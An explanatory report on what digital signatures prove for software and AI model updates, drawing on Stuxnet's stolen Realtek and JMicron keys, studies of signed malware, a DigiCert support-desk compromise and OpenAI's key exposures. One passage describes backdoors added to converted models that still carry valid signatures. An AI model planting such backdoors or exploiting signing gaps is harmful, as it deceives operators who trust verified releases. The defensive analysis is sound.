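# Stolen signing keys and poisoned build pipelines: what past attacks imply for trusting signed military AI models

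## What does a valid signature on an update prove?

A digital signature is a value that a supplier computes from a file with a secret key and sends with the file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file has not changed since it was signed and that the signer could use the secret key. Computers, phones and other devices use this check to determine whether to install an update. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) traces the practice to the makers of operating systems, and in particular to June 1996, when Microsoft announced Authenticode, its signature format for Windows programs. Malware has also passed the check, including the Stuxnet worm in 2010 and poisoned updates from the software company SolarWinds in 2020.

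AI models can reach their users in the same way. A model release is the full set of files that a supplier delivers: the weights (numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves), a configuration file, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads), and the software that runs it all. When an armed force tests and approves a release, it approves one particular set of bytes. Before those bytes run in a vehicle or a headquarters, they may pass through a contractor, a software depot and a disk carried into a network with no outside connection. Nobody can tell by looking at several billion numbers whether they are the approved ones, but a signature check gives a yes or a no without requiring trust in whoever carried the disk. Kalu and Davis argue that signing matters most on routes like this, because a download site's access controls protect a file only while it is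 on the site, while a signature travels with it. They also note that the US Department of Defense now brings open-source software into its systems through its own repositories, such as the Iron Bank container registry, which adds another stop between the author and the user.

### One update, from the developer to the device

Suppose a supplier has a 40-kilobyte update for a field radio, file F. The supplier's computer first runs F through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called the hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash. If any bit of F changes, the hash changes. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), relies on hash functions for which nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, or two inputs with the same hash. The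 hash can therefore stand in for the whole file.

Next the supplier computes a signature from the hash with its signing key. Here is an example with small numbers for RSA, one of the three techniques in the standard. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the signing key is 7. If the hash of F is 4, the signature is 4⁷ mod 33 = 16, where "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33. The radio uses the public key to compute 16³ mod 33 = 4 and finds that this matches the hash of the file it received. If someone has altered F so that its hash is now 5, the radio still gets 4 from the signature, and the check fails. The right signature for 5 would be 14, but computing it takes the signing key, and working that out from the public key means factoring 33.

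Anyone can factor 33, but real RSA signatures use far larger numbers and also pad the hash before signing it. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), the industry rules for publicly trusted code signing, set a minimum of 3,072 bits, and no publicly known method can factor a well-chosen number of that size. But the mathematics doesn't keep the signing key secret. The security of the whole system depends on that secrecy, according to NIST, because anyone who can use the key can sign anything.

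So far the radio's check shows that the holder of some key signed F, but not whose key it is. NIST points out that anyone can generate a pair of keys, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. A certificate addresses this problem. It is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a named organisation. It comes from a certificate authority, a company or other body that others trust to check identities. The authority may hold a certificate from a higher authority, and the chain ends at a trust anchor, usually a public key already in protected storage on the device.

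Some suppliers do not use such a chain. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper by NIST and the US National Security Agency, describes a typical arrangement for firmware, the low-level software built into a device. One organisation writes the code, runs the signing system and installs its own public key in the product. This leaves fewer outside parties to trust. But if the private key is stolen, the supplier has no easy way to replace the public key in devices it has already shipped, because no authority is involved.

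Under the CA/Browser Forum rules, a certificate identifies only the publisher, not a particular piece of software. The issuing authority's warranties cover matters such as identity, authorisation and the accuracy of the certificate, but not the safety of the code. The rules also exclude organisations that run their own certificate system purely for internal use, so an armed force that does this has to set its own standards for who gets a certificate and how fast it can withdraw one.

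Since March 2026, the Forum has required new certificates to expire within 460 days, but a radio may stay in service for decades. The supplier can therefore send the signature to a timestamp authority, an independent service that adds the current time and signs the result. A radio that receives F years later can then verify that the supplier signed it while the certificate was valid.

The authority sometimes has to revoke, or withdraw, a certificate before it expires, most obviously when someone has stolen the signing key. The Forum's rules require it to do so within 24 hours of getting evidence of a theft, and it publishes the revocation in a list that devices can download. It can also backdate the revocation to the earliest suspected misuse. Software should then reject signatures made after that date but still accept files with an earlier timestamp, so that one theft does not disable everything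 the supplier has shipped.

F now goes out with its signature, certificate and timestamp. The radio computes the hash of the file it has received and applies a rule:

> Accept F if Verify(public key, Hash(F), signature) succeeds and the certificate chain is trusted.

NIST calls the mathematical check of a signature "verification" and uses "validation" for that check plus assurance about who owns the key. In practice, a signature is "trusted" if it passes several checks: the certificate chain reaches a trust anchor, the dates are valid, the certificate permits code signing, and the device has no record of a revocation. Okafor, Davis and Torres-Arias (2024), in *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing*, add that the verifier should compare the name on the key with the name it expected, since a valid signature from the wrong company is no use.

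The rule does not cover the source code, the machine that built F, anybody's intentions, or whether F is the latest version. An old update with a known flaw can still have a valid signature, as can a model that the armed force has since replaced. For suppliers concerned about this, Cooper and colleagues recommend including the version number in the signed data and having the device refuse any update that is not newer than the version it already runs.

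### Where the protection begins

An update goes through five main stages, and the signature protects it in only some of them.

| Stage | What happens | Does the signature expose tampering here? |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Programmers write and review the code | No |
| Build | Machines and scripts turn the source into F | No |
| Signing | The signing system hashes F and signs the hash | Only from the moment it computes the hash |
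| Distribution | Servers, mirrors and disks carry F to the device | Yes |
| Verification on the device | The device recomputes the hash and applies the rule | Yes, unless the attacker controls the checking software or the trust anchors |

The signature covers anything added to F before the signing system computes the hash. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of an open framework for protecting software on its way to users, lists real attacks at each stage. In the source-stage attack, someone broke into the server that held the code of the programming language PHP and inserted two malicious changes. SLSA lists SolarWinds as a build-stage attack. If either supplier had then signed its output with a well-guarded key, the signature would have been valid even though the file was harmful.

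Whether a signature reveals an infection depends on whether the file was infected before or after signing, as Randy Abrams of the security company ESET explained on the company's site WeLiveSecurity when Stuxnet came to light. A virus that infects a file after signing breaks the signature, and Windows will not run the file if it needs a valid one. If a virus infects the file before signing, the result is working malware with a valid signature.

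Signature checks on AI models have the same limit. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, built a system that checks signatures while a model loads into a graphics processor's memory. They wanted a check before every use, which is slow on an ordinary processor. Hashing GPT2-XL, a small model by present standards with 1.6 billion weights, could take 26 seconds. Their system ran up to 269 times faster than a baseline that used an ordinary processor. It catches a substitution on the download site, in transit or on the user's own disk, which covers much of what could happen to a model between a depot and a vehicle. But Gan and Ghodsi assume that the supplier's signing process and the certificate system are secure, so their system cannot detect a change made to the weights before signing.

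### What the check establishes and what people infer from it

A valid signature proves only that someone able to use the signing key signed these exact bytes. People usually also infer that the company named in the certificate meant to sign the file, that the file matches the source code its reviewers read, and that it is safe to run.

Suppliers have long said that a signature does not prove software is safe. Microsoft (2013) states that a valid Authenticode signature does not guarantee this, and *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) makes the milder point that signed software may still have bugs. But Microsoft also claims that the signature proves that the particular company signed the program, which is true only while nobody else can use the company's key or get a certificate in its name. Abrams more carefully noted that once a thief has the key, the recipient no longer knows who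 really signed the file, although it still displays a name that the recipient probably trusts.

Which inference fails depends on what the attacker did. If the attacker stole the key, the first inference fails because the company never meant to sign the file and may never have seen it. The other two then lose their support, since both assumed that the file had come through the company's own process. An attacker can also get a file signed without copying a key. Okafor and colleagues consider newer systems that create a fresh key for each signing and tie it to the signer's online account. An attacker can take over that account, compromise the service that vouches for it, or alter the signing program so that it signs something extra. In each case, the verifier learns which identity signed the file but nothing about the conditions under which it was signed.

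A valid signature can also mislead because of fraudulent issuance, in which an attacker persuades or compromises a certificate authority and obtains a certificate that puts the company's name on the attacker's own key. The attacker can then sign malware in the company's name, even if the company guards its own signing key perfectly. Cooper and colleagues attribute this threat to weak vetting of applicants and poor protection of the authority's keys.

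Build tampering is harder to see from inside the company, because the authorised people use the proper key to sign the release they intended to ship. In that sense the first inference still holds, though nobody there meant to sign the code that the attacker had added. The second fails outright because the file no longer matches the source that the reviewers read, and so the inference that the file is safe fails too. Better protection of the key does not help. Since June 2023 the Forum's rules have required suppliers to keep their signing keys in tamper-resistant hardware, which makes the keys much harder to steal, but that hardware will still sign a file that was altered during the build.

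The remaining case is a signer who is authorized to use the key but means harm, whether an employee or the supplier itself. SLSA gives the example of SpySheriff, a malicious program that its producer offered as protection against spyware. The name on such a file can be genuine, and the file can match its source exactly if the harmful part is in the source, but the file is still unsafe. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes the equivalent for AI. Someone who converts a published model to run on smaller hardware can add a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, and still sign the result validly. Cooper and colleagues suggest requiring two people to approve each signing, which makes an attack harder for a lone employee but does little against a supplier whose staff are all complicit. For closed-source software, SLSA offers no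 solution to a malicious producer.

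## How did Stuxnet's drivers come to carry valid signatures?

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, and was designed to sabotage industrial equipment in Iran. It searched Windows computers for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. When it found the controllers it was built for, it changed their code so that the equipment malfunctioned, and it replayed earlier, normal readings to the operators. *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), the security company Symantec's main study of the worm, counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran. *W32.Duqu* (Chien, OMurchu and Falliere, 2012) later identified the target as Iran's uranium enrichment.

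The worm installed two small driver files, mrxcls.sys and mrxnet.sys, on each computer. From early 2010, both had valid signatures in the name of Realtek Semiconductor, a large Taiwanese maker of computer hardware that had nothing to do with either file.

### What Windows required of a driver

A driver is a program that lets the operating system use hardware, such as a network card. A kernel driver runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and every other program. Malware in the kernel can hide files and alter other programs as they start.

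Stuxnet's two drivers loaded and hid the worm; they didn't operate any hardware. Chappell's *The MRXCLS.SYS Malware Loader* describes how mrxcls.sys started with Windows, waited for certain programs to open, two of them from Siemens, and inserted the worm before the program's own code could run. This let Stuxnet survive a restart. The other driver, mrxnet.sys, hid the worm's files on USB drives.

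Under the policy in Microsoft's *Digital Signatures for Kernel Modules on Systems Running Windows Vista* (2007), 64-bit versions of Windows refused to load any unsigned code into the kernel, even for an administrator, while on 32-bit versions a signature was optional. Falliere and colleagues found that Stuxnet exited if it detected a 64-bit system, so it ran only on 32-bit machines. The attackers therefore did not need a stolen key to load their driver, and the earliest known version of Stuxnet, from June 2009, used an unsigned mrxcls.sys.

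Using Realtek's certificate helped the attackers avoid suspicion. Randy Abrams, in ESET's *Why Steal Digital Certificates* (2010), pointed out that they could have bought their own certificate, but it would not have carried a major company's name. Windows installed the drivers signed in Realtek's name without a warning, and anyone who looked at the certificate would see a familiar company. ICS-CERT's *USB Malware Targeting Siemens Control Software (Update C)* (2010), a US government advisory, confirmed that no warning appeared, even though the certificate had expired by then.

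Signed drivers could also get past security software more easily. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, reported in *Myrtus and Guava, Episode 2* (2010) that such software tends to trust signed files and often adds them to its list of safe programs automatically. Kaspersky suggested that this was "maybe" why nobody noticed the worm for months. The unsigned 2009 version had also escaped notice, so the signature can't be the full explanation.

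Writing for Microsoft, Field (2007) explained in *x64 Driver Signing Update* that a main purpose of driver signing was to identify a driver's author so that the company could follow up problems. A stolen key defeats that purpose, so the trail from Stuxnet's drivers led to Realtek rather than to the attackers. Microsoft has since tightened the rules. According to its *Kernel-Mode Code Signing Requirements*, Windows 10 from version 1607 on loads new kernel drivers only if Microsoft itself has signed them.

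### From an unsigned driver to two companies' signatures

Most of the dates below come from Falliere and colleagues. The date of the last driver and the date Realtek learned of the theft come from *Stuxnet Under the Microscope*, ESET's study of the worm by Matrosov, Rodionov and colleagues. The expiry date of Realtek's certificate comes from Kaspersky.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 June 2009 | The attackers compile the earliest known version, with an unsigned mrxcls.sys |
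| 25 January 2010 | They sign mrxcls.sys and the new mrxnet.sys as Realtek |
| 1 March 2010 | They compile a version of the worm that contains the signed drivers |
| 12 June 2010 | Realtek's certificate expires |
| 17 June 2010 | VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, reports the worm |
| 24 June 2010 | Realtek receives notice of the theft |
| 14 July 2010 | Someone compiles a similar driver, jmidebs.sys |
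| 16 July 2010 | The certificate authority, VeriSign, revokes Realtek's certificate |
| 17 July 2010 | ESET finds jmidebs.sys, signed as JMicron Technology, another Taiwanese hardware company |
| 22 July 2010 | VeriSign revokes JMicron's certificate |

The code of mrxcls.sys was a year old when the attackers signed it. *Stuxnet/Duqu*, Kaspersky's December 2011 analysis of the drivers, suggests that the attackers kept a finished master copy, made copies with a different name and settings for each project, and signed some copies depending on the victim.

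The revocation came three weeks after Realtek was notified, whereas the CA/Browser Forum's rules now allow 24 hours. Gutmann (2010) wrote in *A mighty fortress is our PKI, Part II* that VeriSign didn't know it needed to revoke the certificate until the story reached the news.

The attackers compiled the JMicron driver two days before VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate, so the revocation probably did not prompt the change of key. The driver was discovered one day after the revocation. The certificate's expiry in June is a likelier reason for the change, because new signatures made with Realtek's key would not have been valid after that. ESET's Pierre-Marc Bureau, whom Matrosov and colleagues cite, also considered that the attackers might use different certificates for different attacks.

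The driver jmidebs.sys may not have belonged to Stuxnet. Falliere and colleagues assumed that it came from a fourth version of the worm that nobody had recovered. Kaspersky's *Myrtus and Guava, Episode 4* reported only two detections in the days after the file's discovery, one in Russia and one in Ukraine, while the original Stuxnet was infecting about a thousand new computers a day. By the end of 2011 Kaspersky had concluded that the driver was part of a parallel project by the same developers, because no known version of Stuxnet could work with it and its code was intermediate between that of mrxcls.sys and that of the drivers of Duqu, a later spying program. That explanation fits the evidence better than a missing version of a worm that had spread so widely.

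### Whose certificate was it, and how did the attackers get the key?

When ESET first saw the JMicron signature, its researchers did not know whether the attackers had stolen the company's key or tricked the certificate authority into issuing a certificate in its name. Goretsky (2010) reported that ESET's laboratory then found the same certificate on jmidebs.sys and in a package of drivers that JMicron had released for its own storage controllers. The malicious signature must therefore have been made with JMicron's own private key, because a certificate issued to an impostor would have been for a different key. Kaspersky also found 124 programs with the same certificate in its database of trusted software, all of them clean.

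There is less published evidence on Realtek. Kaspersky looked up the certificate in VeriSign's records and found it genuine. This shows that VeriSign issued the certificate, but not who held the key. Gutmann says Realtek had signed vast numbers of its own drivers with that key, which points to theft in this case too.

A certificate is public, so the usual phrase "stolen certificate" is imprecise. The attackers needed to obtain the private key or, as Abrams noted, just break into a computer that could sign with it. Nobody has shown which happened at either company.

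Both companies had offices in the Hsinchu Science Park in Taiwan, which prompted several theories. Falliere and colleagues suggested that someone physically entered both premises, though they labelled their whole account of the attack speculation. Sean (2010) wrote in *Another Signed Stuxnet Binary* that analysts at the Finnish security company F-Secure had first suspected a remote break-in, like the recent Aurora attacks on companies' source code systems, but the shared location made them wonder about physical entry too. Abrams thought the location pointed to an insider. But the park houses a large part of Taiwan's electronics industry, so two neighbouring victims could easily be a coincidence.

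Kaspersky's *Stuxnet and stolen certificates* raised another possibility, that malware such as Zeus had infected both companies. Zeus, a Trojan (a harmful program disguised as a harmless one), could copy keys and certificates from infected computers. The thieves could then have used the keys themselves or sold them. Gutmann considered such theft almost inevitable because many developers left signing keys unprotected, chose easily guessed passwords, or wrote passwords into their build scripts. Abrams doubted that Zeus was the source because it was a tool for bank fraud, and its users probably wanted website certificates for fake banking pages. None of these theories has been established.

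### Why the driver still loaded after revocation

Kaspersky's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions*, published the day after VeriSign revoked the JMicron certificate, said that revocation would not stop the worm from infecting computers or its driver from loading without any warning. In Kaspersky's view, revocation only prevented the attackers from signing anything more with the key.

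It explained that revocation did not affect drivers that were already signed. The attackers had signed theirs in January, while the certificate was valid, and Realtek had also signed its genuine drivers while it was valid. Backdating the revocation to January could have invalidated the malicious drivers' signatures on computers that checked for revocation, but it would also have invalidated the signature on every driver Realtek had signed since then.

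Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, feared that even the ordinary revocation would do harm. JMicron makes drive controllers, and a 64-bit computer that rejects its disk driver may not start. He would not have revoked a certificate that such drivers relied on, because doing so could cause more damage than the malware had, and he called such certificates "too widely-used to revoke". Kaspersky told users that their Realtek and JMicron drivers would keep working, and Gutmann himself wasn't sure of the practical effect. He described revocation checking as hit and miss and asked readers whether anyone was running 64-bit Windows with the checks turned on.

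The Windows kernel checked drivers against its own revocation list, which Microsoft maintained and which took effect only after a restart. A certificate could therefore be revoked by its issuer while the kernel still accepted it. Field's article gives an example from August 2007, when VeriSign revoked the certificate behind Atsiv, a signed driver designed to let unsigned code into the kernel, while Microsoft was still considering whether to add the key to the kernel's list. On the 32-bit machines where Stuxnet ran, Windows would have accepted the driver without a signature, so rejecting the signature could at most have brought back the warning at installation.

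Even the benefit Kaspersky acknowledged came late for Realtek's certificate, which had expired nearly five weeks before VeriSign revoked it. JMicron's certificate was valid until July 2012, so revoking it removed two years of possible use. Gutmann thought users got their real protection from antivirus companies, which had added the worm to their scanners as soon as they knew of it.

Attackers kept using files with the old signature. Kaspersky later examined a computer that attackers had infected in late August 2011, more than a year after the revocation, and found another driver with Realtek's signature, dated 18 March 2010. The driver had the same code as mrxcls.sys but a different name.

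### Duqu and a third certificate

That computer also contained Duqu, which the Laboratory of Cryptography and System Security in Budapest had reported to Symantec in October 2011. Duqu shared much of Stuxnet's code, but it was built to spy on companies, including makers of industrial control systems. One of its drivers had a valid signature from C-Media, an electronics company in Taipei. VeriSign's certificate business, by then part of Symantec, revoked the certificate on 14 October, the day the laboratory made its report. Chien and colleagues wrote that the signature let Duqu get around common security policies and Windows' default restrictions on unknown drivers.

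The security companies disagreed about where this signature came from. eWeek's *Duqu May Have Targeted Certificate Authorities for Encryption Keys* reported that two researchers at McAfee thought it highly likely that the attackers had broken into a certificate authority and generated the key there in C-Media's name. They believed the same of the two Stuxnet certificates. Symantec (2011) replied that it had issued the certificate properly to a genuine customer, and that its investigation pointed to a stolen key. Symantec had an interest in that answer, because a break-in at the authority would have cast doubt on every certificate it had sold. But ESET's comparison counts against McAfee's theory in the JMicron case, and McAfee's updated post on Duqu, *The Day of the Golden Jackal*, does not repeat the claim, though it urges authorities to check their systems.

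Duqu didn't depend on the signature either. McAfee found a second, unsigned driver with almost identical code, and eWeek's *New Duqu Version Discovered in Wild by Symantec* reported another unsigned driver that the attackers had compiled in February 2012.

In 2015 the attackers did need a signature, because their driver was for 64-bit Windows, which required one. Kaspersky's *The Duqu 2.0 persistence module* reports that the driver carried a signature from Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer. Foxconn had used the same certificate in 2013 to sign drivers for Dell laptops, so this was again a company's real certificate. Kaspersky knew of no other malware signed with the certificates from these attacks, which makes it unlikely that the keys were circulating among criminals. It took this as support for the theory that the attackers had hacked the manufacturers, but it had not confirmed a break-in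 at any of them. C-Media and Foxconn are both headquartered outside Hsinchu, so a burglary at the science park would not explain every case.

### How far the case applies to updates

Stuxnet spread on USB drives, through flaws in Windows networking, through shared folders and inside Step 7 project files, not through Realtek or JMicron. Falliere and colleagues suggest that a contractor or an insider may have carried it into the target site. The worm also had to exploit two previously unknown Windows flaws to gain administrator rights. An attacker who poisons a supplier's update can skip both steps, because the supplier's own system delivers the file and the device installs it with the rights it needs.

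Windows recognised certificates from many publishers, so the attackers could have used a key from almost any hardware company. A field radio that accepts only its maker's key would reject a file signed by Realtek, so attackers would have to steal the maker's key.

Network isolation offered limited protection against Stuxnet. The computers that program industrial controllers often have no internet connection, so Stuxnet was designed to reach them on removable drives. An armed force might bring an approved model onto an isolated network the same way. Isolation also delays notice that a certificate has been revoked, because someone has to carry that notice in.

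## How are signing keys lost today, and what does revocation repair?

Stuxnet, Duqu and their relatives carried signatures in the names of four hardware companies. Researchers studied these cases closely because the malware was famous, so the cases reveal little about how often ordinary malware has a valid signature or how its makers usually get one. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) made the first systematic measurement of both for Windows.

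The researchers began with about 70 million files that Symantec's antivirus products had flagged on customers' computers. About one in 67 had a signature. They excluded adware and similar unwanted programs, whose makers often get certificates openly in their own names, and kept only the 325 signed files that at least 20 antivirus engines called malicious. In 136 of them the signature was malformed, mostly because someone had copied it from another program. A copied signature can still help malware evade detection. When the researchers pasted one onto known ransomware, 34 antivirus products missed at least one of the altered files. The other 189 files had correct signatures, made with 111 certificates, and 109 of these files still passed a full signature check in 2017. The earliest sample dated from 2003, seven years before the discovery of Stuxnet.

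A signature doesn't reveal how the signer got the key, so Kim and colleagues looked at what else each certificate had signed. If it had signed both clean software and malware, they inferred that a real company had lost control of its key, because someone who got a certificate by fraud would have little reason to sign anything clean. If it had signed only malware, they suspected that the signer had deceived the certificate authority. By this test, attackers had compromised the keys behind 72 of the 111 certificates. Another 27 came from deceived authorities. In 22 of those cases the applicant had impersonated a real company or person, and in the other five the applicant had used a shell company. Three more certificates belonged to developers whose computers had caught Induc, a virus that inserts itself into programs as the developer compiles them, so the developers signed the infected programs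 themselves. In Symantec's data, 180 infected developer machines accounted for infections on about 93,000 computers.

The researchers emailed 23 of the companies whose keys they thought were compromised, and eight replied. Five had not known about the misuse. One said all its developers had access to the machines that held the key.

A much larger study, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found 11,797 certificates from public authorities that had signed malware. Only about 540 could be classified by cause, mainly using the reasons that authorities publish when they revoke a certificate. Of these, 238 involved a stolen key and 298 a deceived authority. In 2017, stolen keys had been by far the more common cause. This is weak evidence of a shift, because the two studies used different methods and authorities may state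 a reason more often for some kinds of abuse than for others. But if keys had become harder to steal, one would expect a shift towards fraud.

### Keys in hardware and shorter certificates

The industry's main answer to theft was to move keys into tamper-resistant hardware. A program can send such a device a file to sign, but nobody can copy the key out of it. An intruder in a company's network may still be able to send files to the device for signing, but only until the company shuts them out. A group of certificate authorities announced a requirement to store keys this way in late 2016, and Microsoft told authorities to follow it from February 2017. When Kim and colleagues checked the ten largest authorities, only Certum was following the new guidelines. The CA/Browser Forum's hardware rule took effect in June 2023.

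The other change shortened certificate lifetimes. DigiCert's *Moving to 459-day validity for public Code Signing certificates* (2025) explains that the limit fell from 39 months to 460 days. DigiCert issues certificates for 459 days to stay safely within the limit. A thief can therefore make new signatures with a stolen key for at most 15 months, instead of more than three years. Files the thief has already signed and timestamped stay valid after the certificate expires.

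Shorter certificate lifetimes probably do little against fraud. Zhao and colleagues found that about 84% of the certificates that malware makers obtained by deceiving an authority were valid for only one year, compared with 29% of those on clean software. One-year certificates are cheaper, and a malware maker can expect to lose the certificate once someone detects the malware.

### The attack on DigiCert's support desk

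In April 2026 criminals obtained certificates in the names of real companies from DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, without stealing any of those companies' keys. *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise (Mozilla Bug 2033170)* (NewMaxx, 2026) summarises DigiCert's detailed published incident report date by date.

On 2 April someone posing as a customer contacted DigiCert's support staff by chat and sent a ZIP file that supposedly contained a screenshot. It actually contained a Windows screensaver file, which runs like any other program. Security software blocked the file four times. According to Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware*, the support analyst kept trying to open it, since opening customers' files is part of the job, and the fifth attempt infected the computer. DigiCert found and isolated the machine the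 next day and believed the incident was over.

The same trick infected a second analyst's computer on 4 April, according to Botcrawl's *DigiCert Revokes 60 Code Signing Certificates After Support Malware Incident*. That computer did not have the security software that had caught the first infection, and DigiCert's investigators had not checked which support computers lacked it. They did not find the second infection until 14 April.

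The attacker used this computer to get into an internal support portal, where analysts could view a customer's account as the customer would see it. The attacker could not place or change orders there, but the portal displayed initialization codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved and customers had not yet collected. Walton (2026) explains in *Introducing CylindricalCanine* that a customer uses the code to activate a hardware token, a small device that holds the signing key. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack* quotes DigiCert's admission that a code and an approved order were enough to get the certificate. DigiCert had assumed that only the customer would have the code.

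The attacker collected 27 extended validation certificates this way and used at least 11 of them to sign malware called Zhong Stealer. An authority has to check applicants for these certificates more strictly than usual, but the checks did not help because DigiCert had vetted genuine customers and then let someone else collect their certificates. According to heise's *After malware attack*, the affected customers included the computer makers Lenovo and Shuttle.

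DigiCert discovered the theft largely thanks to outsiders. From 5 April it received reports of malware signed with DigiCert certificates, but at first it handled them as routine complaints. Aaron Walton's team at the security company Expel had followed the group's signed malware since 2024, and attributes it to Chinese cybercriminals. The team noticed that the group had suddenly started to use DigiCert certificates, some in the names of companies that had held DigiCert certificates before. After the team reported this, DigiCert reopened its investigation. Outside reports identified 11 of the 27 certificates, and DigiCert found the other 16. By 17 April it had revoked 60 certificates: these 27 and another 33 that it could not confirm were under the customer's control. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) notes that DigiCert called itself "lucky" that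 a researcher had come forward.

Storing keys in hardware could not have protected these customers. A hardware token prevents anyone from copying the key inside it, but the attacker did not need to copy a customer's key. The attacker installed the certificates, so each one tied a customer's name to a key the attacker controlled, whether or not that key was in a token.

A field radio would accept a file signed with such a certificate if it trusts any certificate that a recognised authority has issued in the maker's name, but not if it accepts only the maker's own key. An armed force can avoid relying on DigiCert by running its own authority, but it still needs a procedure for issuing certificates, and its support staff may be able to see more of that procedure than they should. DigiCert has since hidden the codes from support staff and restricted the file types customers can send them.

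### OpenAI's two exposures

OpenAI had to replace the signing certificate for its Mac apps twice in the spring of 2026. An attack on Axios, a widely used library for making web requests, forced the first replacement. On 31 March attackers hijacked a developer's account and published two infected versions of the library. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the unrelated news outlet Axios, reports that Google linked the wider campaign to a North Korean group.

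On the same day, an automated workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded one of the infected versions and ran it. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the workflow had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT, Codex, Codex CLI and Atlas. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not copied the certificate, partly because of the order in which the workflow ran the malware and loaded the certificate. OpenAI treated the certificate as compromised anyway.

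OpenAI blamed a configuration error. The workflow identified one of its components by a floating tag, which can later point to a different version, instead of by the hash of an exact version. It also had no minimum age for new packages, so it could install one on the day it appeared.

The second exposure came in May, when malware spread through TanStack, another set of open-source libraries, and infected two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the attackers took a limited number of credentials from source code repositories that the two employees could access. Those repositories contained signing certificates, and the incident affected OpenAI's signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI had begun introducing a waiting period for new packages after the first incident, but it had not yet reached these two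 computers.

OpenAI hired outside investigators each time and found no misuse of the keys, which signed apps rather than model weights. The evidence for this is fairly good on Macs. By default, macOS blocks a newly downloaded app unless Apple has notarized it, meaning Apple has scanned the app and recorded its approval. OpenAI reviewed every notarization made with its credentials and found only ones it expected. It did not describe a comparable record for Windows or Android.

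Without such a record, a company may never learn what someone else has signed with its key. The five companies first heard of the misuse from researchers. Kim and colleagues proposed that signing tools log each signature and report it to the certificate's owner. This would help if the thief used the company's own signing system, but a thief with a copy of the key could use a tool that doesn't report signatures.

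### How a device applies a revocation

Revocation starts when someone notices the misuse and tells the authority that issued the certificate. The authority chooses a revocation date and adds the certificate to its signed revocation list. Many authorities also run a server that a device can ask about a single certificate. When a device checks a file, it compares the file's timestamp with the dates it has for the certificate:

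A verifier should accept the signature if the timestamp falls between the certificate's issue and expiry dates and, if the authority has revoked the certificate, before the revocation date.

A signature without a timestamp stops being valid when its certificate expires or is revoked. A thief can't evade revocation by claiming an earlier signing date, because an independent timestamp authority supplies the date.

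Suppose a supplier's certificate dates from 1 March. The supplier signs an update on 1 April, a thief signs malware with the same key on 10 June, the supplier signs another update on 1 July, and someone discovers the malware on 1 August. All three files have timestamps. The authority has to choose a revocation date:

| Revocation date | Update of 1 April | Malware of 10 June | Update of 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
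| 1 August, the discovery | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| 10 June, the first misuse | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| 1 March, the issue date | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

Revocation from the latest date invalidates only new signatures. Revocation from the middle date also invalidates the malware's signature, along with those of any genuine updates the supplier signed after the theft. According to Kim and colleagues, VeriSign's revocation of Realtek's certificate took effect from the day the attackers signed Stuxnet's driver, which invalidated the genuine Realtek files signed after that day. Kaspersky had told users in July 2010 that their Realtek drivers would keep working, but on a computer that applied the backdated revocation, only drivers signed before that day would have done so.

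The middle date also requires the authority to know when the misuse began. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,354 revoked certificates that had signed timestamped malware. In 322 cases the authority had set the date too late, which left 2,792 malicious files valid. For 941 of the certificates, the authority had avoided this problem by setting the date to the issue date or earlier, which the researchers call hard revocation.

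If an impostor has had a certificate from the start, hard revocation does not harm the customer, who has never signed anything with it. This was one reason DigiCert used hard revocation for the 27 stolen certificates, which its customers had not yet collected. DigiCert also backdated the 33 precautionary revocations, though some of the affected customers may already have signed software. NewMaxx advised anyone in that position to sign the software again with a new certificate.

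Revocation works only if the device receives the revocation information. *The Broken Shield*, a 2018 study of revocation on Windows by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, found that some computers kept trusting revoked certificates because this information had not reached them.

Most misused certificates are never revoked. Certificate authorities had revoked 27 of the 111 in the 2017 study, and 2,072 of the 11,797 in the study by Zhao and colleagues, or about 18%. In the 2017 study, the rate was lowest for compromised keys, at 15%, compared with 41% where someone had stolen a company's identity and 80% for shell companies. One likely reason is that revoking a compromised key's certificate can also disable a real company's products.

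Sometimes an authority can no longer revoke a certificate. By default, Windows requires the same authority certificate that issued a signer's certificate to sign the revocation list. If the authority's certificate has expired and the authority has destroyed its key, as some rules require, it can't issue a new list. Zhao and colleagues call the affected signers' certificates "ghost certificates". They found that 3,789 of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates met these conditions. Timestamped malware signed with one of them can stay valid indefinitely, unless the computer blocks it another way.

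### The cost of revoking at once

OpenAI announced its first exposure on 10 April and scheduled the certificate's revocation for 8 May. It announced the second on 13 May and scheduled that revocation for 12 June. Both times, OpenAI said that revoking the certificate would make macOS block new downloads and first launches of any app signed with it. It wanted to give users about a month to install versions with the new certificate first.

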